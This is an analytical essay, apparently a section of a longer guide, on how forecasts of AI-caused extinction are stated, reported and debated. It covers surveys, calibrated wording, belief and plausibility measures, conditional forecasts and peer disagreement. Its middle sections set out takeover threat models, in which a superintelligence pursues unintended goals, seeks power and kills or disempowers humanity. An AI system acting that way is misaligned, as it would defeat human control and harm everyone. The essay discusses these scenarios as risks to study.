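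People who play down the danger can make the same mistake. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not", citing a table of the concerns that researchers mentioned most often. Malicious use came first, followed by misuse and misinformation. But a researcher who mentions fraud may also think that extinction has a 5% chance. Even malicious use had a frequency of only 10.6%, so a concern could be missing from the great majority of answers and still be among the most common. The table is good evidence of what comes to researchers' minds first but poor evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is, just as a survey that asks only about extinction is poor evidence of how much they worry about it compared with other problems.

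### Do the numbers mean anything?

Some critics object to the numbers themselves, however carefully journalists report them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the most detailed case. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to someone who doubts it only by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, by deriving it from a reliable theory, or by relying on personal judgement. Astronomers can use the first two methods for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. Forecasters of AI extinction have only their personal judgement, because there are no past cases and no such theory.

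Tegmark's asteroid comparison would be misleading even if the survey had been reported correctly. If half of all astronomers gave an asteroid a 10% chance of hitting the Earth, they would have measured its orbit, and others could repeat the measurements. AI Impacts had asked the AI researchers for their "current best guesses" in a questionnaire.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record, often the reason people trust a forecaster's judgement, is no help with very rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even for something with a one-in-a-million chance. With one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of identifying the better forecaster from the results, and with another, about a trillion. A superforecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks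 for an entire career without anyone noticing.

Pooling many opinions doesn't remove the problem if the forecasters share the same biases. Shendruk dismissed the practice as turning "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, has similar doubts. He declined to take part in the 2023 survey, partly because some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. He told Scientific American that most respondents were probably not "performing a careful risk analysis". Hinton expressed the same doubt in his remark about wild guesses.

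The public seldom hears p(doom) estimates as guesses. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that every p(doom) is only a degree of belief, but viewers who hear an investment strategist put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 50/50 will understandably take it for a fact about the world. Axios wrote after Hubinger's post that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Experts and officials can also interpret the same figure in opposite ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by giving a p(doom) of 15% and describing it as techno-optimism.

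These are good reasons to distrust the numbers' precision, but weaker reasons to stop asking for them. AI Impacts replied to its critics that every policy on AI is already a bet on someone's guess about the future. A government that leaves the technology alone is acting on a belief that the risk is small enough, even if no official has written down a figure. Asking for the figure lets others challenge the belief. When Tegmark debated AI policy with the analyst Dean Ball, for instance, Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%. Without those figures, listeners might have thought that the two disagreed mainly about the merits of regulation. The surveys also showed that many AI researchers were worried, when people often assumed that none were, and this finding doesn't depend on how well the researchers can forecast.

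Narayanan and Kapoor also have to guess. They advise governments against restricting AI development because restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. One can judge whether a policy would raise or lower a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but that judgement also concerns events without precedent and deserves the same scrutiny as a p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor also list several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the danger, but they choose not to examine reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle for making law, but it cannot show that the estimates are too high.

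The two camps agree on more than the argument suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they think anyone who publishes a forecast should explain the evidence and method behind it. AI Impacts says readers should treat its results as rough estimates. On the arguments so far, a p(doom) is worth reporting as a statement of what someone believes, and only to about the nearest order of magnitude. Two people who give 0.1% and 10% really disagree, but readers can infer little from a difference as small as that between 10% and 12%.

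### Ranges and calibrated words

A range is the simplest way to show that an estimate is uncertain, but ranges can mean different things. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of AI specialists in the 2022 tournament put extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. This range shows how much the specialists disagreed, and each of them may have been quite sure of their own figure. A range can also express one person's doubt. Someone might bet on an event at odds that imply a 1% chance, bet against it at odds that imply 10%, and refuse bets at any odds in between. Hinton's 10–20% looks like this second kind, but it is narrow for what he calls a wild guess. A range that narrow makes an estimate look more like a measurement, so people who give one should explain what it covers.

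Climate scientists have had to solve a similar problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its authors two separate scales. The likelihood scale attaches a fixed range of probabilities to each term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
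| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and describes how well founded a finding is. Authors choose a level based on how much good evidence there is, how consistent that evidence is, and how much experts agree. Likelihood has a separate scale because a coin toss and an unexplored question can both seem to call for a 50% probability, although people understand only the coin toss. The panel normally uses likelihood terms only for findings in which its authors have high or very high confidence.

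The confidence scale would suit forecasts of AI catastrophe well. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that such forecasts lack both a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion, which are close to the two things the IPCC asks its authors to consider. Few people on either side could object to the label "low confidence". But under the panel's usual practice, a low-confidence forecast would not receive a likelihood term. The public would learn only that the experts don't know, which is true but conceals that some of them think the danger is considerable.

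The likelihood scale fits less well. On this scale, a 15% chance of human extinction is "unlikely", which most people would take to mean that they can stop worrying. The term "exceptionally unlikely" would cover the estimates of four of the ten experts in the earlier example, but also an estimate of one in a billion. Much of the dispute between sceptics is about differences among these very low probabilities, which the scale does not distinguish.

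Readers also misunderstand the terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and state what probability each term conveyed. Their answers were too close to 50%. They typically took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10%. Showing them the panel's definitions did not solve the problem, but putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their answers closer to what the panel meant.

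Budescu and colleagues later repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages and found much the same pattern everywhere (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). In American samples, people's interpretations also varied with their politics and their existing views on climate change. Vague wording seems to let readers interpret a statement to fit what they already believe.

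The participants in these experiments did not read about AI, so applying the results to p(doom) requires some caution. If the pattern carries over, a sceptic who calls extinction "very unlikely" will leave many readers with a higher estimate than intended, and a warner who calls it "very likely" will leave many with a lower one. Both could prevent this by adding a number. That would bring back the false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about, but words with a range, such as "very unlikely (below 1%)", are less likely to mislead than either words or an exact figure alone.

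### Belief and plausibility

Confidence labels can't be used in calculations. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes measuring ignorance separately, using Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for reasoning with incomplete evidence. The theory defines "belief" as the strength of the evidence for a claim, and "plausibility" as 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

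Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, or about 17%. At most four sides could have one, so plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%. A person who had to give a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but they would be assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

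The same calculation works for a catastrophe. Suppose an analyst assigns 5% of the total weight to evidence that AI will cause human extinction and 35% to evidence that it will not, and leaves 60% uncommitted because nobody knows enough. Belief in extinction is 5%, and plausibility is 100% minus 35%, or 65%. To get a single probability, Lohn's formula divides the evidence for extinction by all the evidence that points either way, 5/(5 + 35), which gives 12.5%. Splitting the uncommitted 60% equally between the two outcomes would give 35%. Someone who heard only "12.5%" would not know that 60% of the weight was uncommitted, or that another reasonable method would almost triple the figure.

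The same p(doom) can therefore reflect very different states of knowledge. Lohn shows that someone could arrive at 25%, the concerned group's median in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, with solid evidence on both sides or with almost no evidence on either. Mathematically, this group and the sceptics, at 0.1%, could even have seen equally strong evidence *for* catastrophe and differed only over the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. The reasons the two groups gave suggest otherwise, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

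How to combine experts' estimates also depends on whether their doubt reflects ignorance or contrary evidence. Suppose two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they worked independently, and each has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, their evidence adds up to a combined belief of 32%. If they worked independently but the remaining 85% and 80% represent evidence *against* catastrophe, each strengthens the other's case for safety, and the standard rule for combining them gives 4.2%. If they read the same articles and judged them differently, Lohn recommends a method that, when neither expert reports any ignorance, amounts to the geometric mean of odds and gives about 17%. Readers of a survey that records only "15%" and "20%" cannot know which of these answers is right.

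Lohn admits that belief and plausibility are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable", that different rules for combining them can give strange results, and that analysts have had much less practice with them than with probabilities. There is also no agreed way to decide that 35% of the evidence counts against extinction rather than 20% or 50%. For most purposes, Lohn's simplest suggestion may be the most useful. After asking an expert for a probability, an interviewer should ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and then how strong the evidence is that it won't.

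The terms could also mislead the public in new ways. Many people would hear "65% plausible" as a 65% chance, and Lohn expects that high plausibility figures might lead to more aggressive policy. "Belief" could mislead in the opposite direction. A belief of 5% sounds like 95% confidence that nothing will happen, but the analyst in the example assigned only 35% to that outcome. Anyone who uses these measures in public should give both figures and state how much of the question is unanswered.

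## What is the difference between "AI will kill everyone" and "AI would kill everyone if it were built"?

A single figure for the chance that AI causes human extinction combines the answers to two questions: whether anyone will build superintelligence, and what will happen if someone does. The arithmetic is:

chance of extinction = (chance that someone builds superintelligence × chance of extinction if they do) + (chance that nobody builds it × chance of extinction from AI anyway)

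The second bracket is usually small. It covers dangers from weaker AI, such as a terrorist using it to design a pandemic. If this bracket is zero, two forecasters, Ada and Ben, can reach 9% in very different ways.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone builds superintelligence this century | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of human extinction if someone does | 90% | 10% |
| Overall chance of extinction | 9% | 9% |
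| Overall, if a ban takes 5 percentage points off the first row | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| Overall, if safety research takes 5 points off the second row | 8.5% | 4.5% |

Ada thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal but that attempts to build it will probably fail, so she wants governments to forbid them. Ben thinks it is coming and will probably go well. He would fund safety research instead, and might oppose a ban that delayed new medicines. If they learned that a company was about to build superintelligence, Ada's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone would jump from 9% to 90%, while Ben's would rise from 9% to 10%.

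### The book and its condition

The best-known conditional forecast is the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI safety, and Soares is its president. Their full claim is narrower than the title. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The claim has no date, and it does not cover a system built after a breakthrough in alignment.

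The argument has six main steps:

1. Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in new circumstances.
2. Training a system to succeed makes it act as though it wants things. A chess engine defends its queen because that helps to win games, whether or not it has any feelings about winning.
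3. The system's wants will not be the ones its makers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and people ended up craving ice cream.
4. A superintelligence with such aims would kill people as a side effect, perhaps by using up the oxygen or by making sure that nobody could build a rival.
5. Humanity would lose the fight, as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would lose to a modern army.
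6. There would be no second attempt. Some faults in a space probe appear only after launch, when engineers can no longer reach it, and a superintelligence's faults might appear only once it could do enormous damage.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should sign a treaty to monitor advanced computer chips and halt all research that could lead to superintelligence. The proposal would make no sense if they thought the disaster was unavoidable.

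### How it became a prophecy

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* nevertheless describes the authors as believing that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone. Its headline replies to a prediction that the book's title does not make. National Public Radio interviewed Soares the month the book came out, and the member station WBHM ran the story as *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. The photo caption on Michigan Public's copy (2025) was more accurate, describing Soares as warning that time was running out to *stop* a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

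Yudkowsky and Soares are partly responsible for the confusion. They write that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", so Reason had some grounds for its first "inevitably". When the radio reporter asked whether everything around us would really be gone in a few years, Soares answered that it "could be a couple of years, could be a dozen years", without repeating the condition. He was more careful on the podcast Clearer Thinking. When the host asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all if we built it, he began his answer with the condition about current methods and understanding. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once gave the columnist Kevin Roose an unconditional forecast, telling him he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

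Other readers kept the two questions apart, and some resemble Ada and Ben. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts the claim in the book's title but thinks nobody is likely to succeed in building it, and expects the leading companies to end up with AI that is superhuman only in some respects. Like Ada, the reviewer doesn't think a democratic society should let them try. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is closer to Ben, estimating a 90% chance that someone eventually builds superintelligence and, if they do, about a 3% chance that it kills or disempowers humanity. The blogger prioritizes alignment research and complains, among other things, that the book leaves readers thinking only a ban could help.

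### Objections to the conditional itself

Reason disputes the inference that a sufficiently intelligent system must have goals. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, which makes every sufficiently intelligent system an agent by definition. But Google Maps predicts journey times without steering the car. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online notes that good prediction sometimes requires steering, because some predictions depend on running experiments. Reason replies that a system unable to run experiments will just predict less well.

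That is a fair criticism of the definition, but it offers little reassurance about the danger because companies are going beyond prediction. Reason describes language models as having "no ability to act in the world", and the goal-setting parts of AI agents as conventional software that people can read. But Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says developers train agents by reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can". The Argument's reviewer has a better version of the objection, which is that the book barely argues for the claim that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about this claim. Even if such a system is possible, companies that want to sell AI employees may build systems that do have long-term goals.

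Kraus doubts that evolution is a good guide to training, because no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause, test a system and change it. The authors concede that some comparisons make alignment look easier. They then point out that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, cannot copy or improve themselves, but Kraus notes that this is just another analogy.

A stronger objection is that AI could do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are clever enough to help and still safe enough to use. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives no single current approach better than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control, but he hopes that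 AI systems will work out the answer as they improve.

Each generation of AI might help make the next one safe. The authors answer that a system people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so relying on earlier successes would be like sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Their argument assumes a fairly sharp line between the two kinds of system, and Kraus points out that they don't make clear why they expect one.

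Some critics accept that a superintelligence might be hostile but doubt that it would win. Aaronson, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suspects there are "practical bottlenecks" that the book does not fully account for, and *Reason* argues that markets and societies are too unpredictable for any intelligence to steer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn from simulations, leave wide margins for error in its designs and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Their reply is more convincing for a vastly superior mind than for one slightly better than the best humans. *The Argument*'s reviewer accepts that a superintelligence would win, and compares human plans to contain one to a five-year-old's plans to trick a parent. Aaronson thinks that agreeing with even a quarter of the book justifies more caution.

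Kraus also complains that society doesn't adapt to advancing AI in the book's takeover story. Its fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulation. In reality, by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. Kraus was right that people would notice the danger before superintelligence was built, but this does not show that they will respond well.

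### Multiplying the steps

One way to estimate a conditional probability is to break the argument into steps and multiply their probabilities. The standard example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
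|---|---|
| People can feasibly build highly capable AI that makes plans and pursues goals | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
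| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. The first two multiply to 52% and the other four to about 10%, so the estimated risk if the technology is feasible and attractive to build was about twice the overall estimate. Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to above 10% by May 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Bentham's Bulldog used a similar chain of probabilities in a review of the book: someone builds superintelligence (90%), ordinary training fails to align it (30%), better methods fail too (30%), no near-disaster leads people to shut it down (40%), and it is able to defeat humanity (80%). Multiplying these gives 2.6%, a risk the blogger considers outrageously high.

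*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by a MIRI researcher, attributes the low total to what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. Five steps at 80% each come to only 33%. People who reason this way also tend to forget that the estimate for each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. If two attempts at alignment have already failed, alignment is probably harder than it seemed, so the next safeguard is less likely to work. They also overlook alternative routes. The blogger put a separate 8% on people misusing AI, which the 2.6% does not include.

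The same trick can make a catastrophe look likely. In the reply's example, someone grants humanity a seemingly generous 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year, which compounds to a 63% chance of extinction over a century. Using too few steps can also mislead, because a vivid story that goes straight from "someone builds it" to "everyone dies" can hide several doubtful assumptions.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for not multiplying probabilities. In their online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, they explain that the Sable story is not a prediction, and that any detailed story becomes very unlikely after a few choices, but the outcome may still be predictable if many paths lead to it. This is a good argument when the paths are independent, but if they all require alignment to fail, adding more paths does not make that failure more likely.

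Scott Alexander's *Book Review* considers how a sceptic might add up possible delays (in building the AI, in its spread through the economy, in its becoming more powerful than people) to argue that the danger is a century away. Alexander finds it hard to choose probabilities that put the danger that far off without leaving at least a 5–10% chance of the full disaster within the next decade. Forecasters on either side could redo their own calculations with fewer or more steps to check how much the answer depends on how they divided the problem.

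### Christiano's forecasts

Christiano's September 2026 forecast about superintelligence built "without more robust alignment" is milder than the book's because it treats mass death as a possible rather than certain result of losing control. In a footnote, Christiano puts the overall risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and describes these numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the result of a precise model.

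In a November interview with Patel, Christiano gave a roughly one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano described the risk of AI takeover in that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and put it significantly above 10% at full speed. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the two full-speed figures imply a takeover risk of more than 30% once superintelligence exists. A week earlier, in a lecture that Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, Christiano had called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible.

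Christiano's coin flip assumes that people don't slow down, while September's 15% allows for the possibility that they do, so a reader who compares the two will wrongly think that his estimate has more than tripled. The one-year figures are comparable, and they rose from 4% to about 10%.

Some journalists preserved these distinctions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the overall risk and the higher full-speed risk separately. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, began by describing the risk as a coin toss over "the next year or so". This omitted the full-speed condition and shortened the period from three years to about one, although the article later quotes Christiano's words about the most rapid trajectory. Wells's subtitle was "AI will probably kill most of us". The lecture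 had made a different unconditional claim, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which could be true even if the probability of dying that way was well below 50%.

### How a sound conditional can mislead

Listeners often assume the condition will be met, especially when companies have announced that they intend to meet it. The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends giving one figure for the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques, and another for the overall risk. One commenter expected people to quote the first as if it were the second. Doing so could greatly exaggerate the danger, since techniques will probably change before anyone builds superintelligence. Speakers can reduce the confusion by saying how likely they think the condition is to be met.

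The condition may also be too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been met. It is unclear how different a method must be before it no longer counts as "remotely like current techniques". The MIRI researcher thinks there might be several "paradigm shifts" before superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived after two such shifts and everyone survived, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that their claim had never applied. Christiano's "more robust alignment" is similarly vague, and one of the first commenters on the statement asked what "superintelligence" meant.

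A condition can also be so narrow that people learn almost nothing from the forecast. If "more robust alignment" means enough alignment to keep control, Christiano is claiming only that people who build superintelligence without the means to control it will lose control of it. The Argument's reviewer is most confident about an AI that outperforms every human, carries out long-term plans and has no particular wish for people to live happily. Few would dispute that such a system could be fatal, because the condition already includes most of what the two sides disagree about.

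Reassurances can be just as empty. "AI will be safe if we regulate it properly" is true by definition if "properly" means "well enough to make it safe". Reason's headline has the opposite fault, because it omits a condition that the article's argument depends on. Much of the article is about systems that predict without pursuing goals, but the headline covers all superintelligent AI. A useful test of a warning or reassurance is whether someone could check that its condition had been met without knowing the outcome.

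### Why a warning needs a condition

When a lookout shouts that the ship is going to hit a rock, everyone understands that it will unless someone turns the wheel. Anyone who gives a warning to change people's behaviour has to say what to expect if they carry on and what to expect if they act. An overall probability can't show these separately, because it already includes a guess about whether people will act. For example, Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% includes some allowance for a possible treaty on superintelligence. A government deciding whether to sign one would need to know the risk with and without it.

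Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) partly for this reason and wants "action-conditional doom" instead. He suggests asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters on his post asked whose policy this meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. Giving two probabilities, one for the present course and one for a specified alternative, would avoid both problems. Christiano partly did this in his lecture. He gave even odds at full speed and hoped government action would lower them, but he described the odds with government action only as "exceptionally high".

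The MIRI researcher describes the institute's message as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope", and objects to people giving a low p(doom) because humanity might stop. Such a figure can be accurate and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose Ada thinks superintelligence would be 90% likely to kill everyone if it were built, but gives only a 10% chance that it will be built because she expects governments to ban it. Her overall risk estimate is 9%. If a minister sees that figure and decides a ban is unnecessary, the risk by Ada's estimates will climb towards 90%.

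## May a forecaster stay nearly certain when informed people disagree?

A few people who warn of AI catastrophe are almost sure it will happen. Axios gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) as 99.99%, and lists of such estimates usually put Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. Most informed people, including most who work on AI risk, give far lower figures. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers have debated how confident someone may remain after learning that equally capable people have studied the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. They have not settled this problem, called peer disagreement, but their competing answers have fairly similar implications for near certainty.

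### Disagreement between equals

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends are equally good at judging horse races, and one is confident that Horse A won a close race while the other is just as confident that Horse B did. On this equal weight view, each should think there is a 50% chance that they are right. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right whenever they disagreed, then after many races she could conclude that she was the better judge without checking any results. Elga considers this absurd because the disagreements alone are no evidence about who made the mistakes.

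The same approach covers people who are not equals. A person sets aside their own reasoning about the disputed question, estimates how likely it is that the other person would be right if they disagreed, and gives the other's opinion that much weight.

Being nearly certain at first does not justify staying so when an informed person disagrees. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, shows this with a lottery of a million tickets, in which each ticket's number is the sum of three figures printed on it. Someone does the sum for a friend's ticket, finds that it has lost, and is reasonably more than 99.9999% sure. Then the friend does the sum and announces that she has won. Christensen concludes that the first person should become much less confident. If each of them gets one sum in a hundred wrong, and a wrong sum is equally likely to produce any ticket number, the chance that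 she has won is now about one half.

Christensen allows some exceptions. If two friends split a restaurant bill and one calculates $43 each while the other calculates $45, both should doubt their arithmetic. But if the second friend calculates $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first can stay confident. Comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second friend evidently hasn't done it.

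Thomas Kelly took the opposite side in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). Kelly argued that a person who has weighed the evidence correctly may keep their belief when a peer has weighed it incorrectly and disagrees. Just as one of two equally strong chess players can win a particular game, one of two equally good thinkers can do better on a particular question. Kelly also pointed out that the amount of actual disagreement can be an accident. If a tyrant killed everyone who held one view, the survivors' unanimity would be no evidence against that view. Christensen answered that Kelly's reasoning would let a diner ignore seventeen companions who had all calculated a share of the bill different from the diner's.

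In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) gives peers' opinions more weight than before. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues one at a time, all of whom reject it. The mathematician should no longer be practically certain, because people who have reasoned correctly cannot always tell that they have. Kelly still rejects equal weight, because a good argument keeps some of its force after a peer dismisses it, and two overconfident people do not become reasonable by finding that they agree. But as more independent peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more relative to the original evidence.

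The equal weight view is also awkward to hold because many good philosophers reject it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that a rule of always giving ground can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself, and he recommends exempting that one subject. In *Disagreement*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen admitted that he was less confident in conciliation because other experts doubt it.

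This dispute offers little support to a near-certain forecaster. Under Kelly's later position, too, people who are practically certain must become less so when informed peers disagree. Under the 2005 position, Yampolskiy could stay at 99.99% only if he has in fact judged the evidence correctly, and his listeners are still trying to find out whether he has.

### What a little doubt does to 99.99%

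Suppose a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% meets an informed person who puts it at 10%, and gives that person's opinion a weight of only 5%. The forecaster's new estimate is (0.95 × 99.99%) + (0.05 × 10%), or about 95.5%. This raises the estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe from one in 10,000 to about one in 22. A sceptic who starts at 0.01% and gives the same 10% estimate the same weight rises to about 0.5%, roughly fifty times the original estimate.

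| Original estimate | With 5% weight on a peer who says 10% | With equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 95.5% | 55% |
| 95% | 90.8% | 52.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |

The warner moves by more percentage points than the sceptic because the peer's estimate of 10% is much closer to the sceptic's. A peer at 90% would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 4.5%. Adding more nines to the warner's initial estimate hardly changes the result. Yampolskiy has at different times given figures from 99% to 99.999999%, and putting 5% weight on a peer at 10% brings them all to between 94% and 96%.

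The calculation treats 5% as the chance that the other person, and not the forecaster, has read the evidence correctly. Averaging the odds geometrically, with the same weights, would leave the warner at 99.98% and the sceptic at 0.014%. But that method suits people whose readings of the same evidence differ slightly, and 10% is very far from 99.99%.

Both people must also be forecasting the same thing. Yudkowsky's near certainty is mainly about what would happen if superintelligence were built with roughly current methods. Someone who puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 10% because they expect governments to stop it from being built may not disagree with him.

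Finally, the calculation assumes that the forecaster has not already allowed for being wrong. Yampolskiy could answer that his 99.99% already allows for it. But the person who estimates 10% expects humanity to survive with 90% probability, so Yampolskiy must then give that person at most about a one in 9,000 chance of being right. A sceptic who defends 0.01% in the same way must give that person at most a one in 1,000 chance. It is hard to see what could justify trusting one's own judgement that much more than an informed critic's about an event without precedent.

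### Who counts as a peer?

A near-certain forecaster may reply that the critics are not peers. Elga accepts this kind of reply in some cases. He gives an example to answer the objection that the equal weight view would make people give up every controversial opinion. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun could each say much the same about the other.

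The reply is much weaker against people who share most of the forecaster's assumptions. Paul Christiano also expects superintelligence soon and fears that people will lose control of it, yet he puts the overall risk over three years at 15%. At the February 2026 summit of people who work on existential risk, about three-quarters of the answers were 50% or lower. *p(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, a post based on a search of 392 podcast episodes, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why some people accept his arguments but give lower odds. He compares them to optimistic young scientists who charge ahead with "no ideas of the difficulties". This is hard to believe of Christiano, who has spent years on alignment, though it may be true of some others.

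Sceptics who put the risk near zero also face disagreement from informed people on their own side. Superforecasters are among the groups least worried about AI, but their median forecast in 2022 for AI-caused extinction alone was 0.38%, which is 38 times as high as an estimate of 0.01%.

Christensen's $450 exception doesn't cover the case for near-certain catastrophe either. The exception holds because anyone can see that one share of a bill cannot exceed the total. The book's argument can't be checked that easily, since it has several steps that capable people have examined and rejected.

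### The reply that arguments should decide

*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises readers to compare the two sides' arguments and to treat any explanation of the disagreement as an afterthought. This is good advice for people with the time and background to follow it, since an argument can be sound even if many people reject it. But those readers can still misjudge the arguments. When others have also assessed the arguments and reached a different answer, that is some evidence of a mistake, though it doesn't show whose.

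Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that the disagreement is a bad sign. They compare AI to alchemy because experts in a mature field do not normally disagree this much about how a machine works. A field's immaturity is usually reassuring, since physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can grow more capable systems without understanding them. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs in the same way. If two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warned that the radiation might kill distant civilians and the rest scoffed, few people would find the disagreement comforting.

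This is persuasive against complacency, but it also counts against near certainty. An alchemist who doesn't know what is in the furnace cannot be 99.99% sure that it will explode. If nobody understands AI well enough to promise that it will be safe, probably nobody understands it well enough to rule out that present methods, or modest improvements on them, will work. The *Book Review* on the blog Bayesian Investor urges readers to take the danger seriously, but finds the book's arguments weakest where they depart furthest from mainstream expert opinion.

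Near certainty is sometimes justified even when a forecaster knows little about the process. Someone who has no idea how a lottery machine works can still be sure that a particular ticket will lose, because almost all tickets do. A defender of the book could say that very few of the aims an AI might acquire would let people survive, so nobody needs to know which aims it will have. This works if training produces aims more or less at random, but many critics think that developers can steer it. Christensen's example shows that even a lottery player's confidence can collapse when somebody else checks the ticket. Dissent about AI is weaker evidence than that, because a wrong sum would match the winning number only about once in a million times, whereas people can easily reach a wrong verdict about AI.

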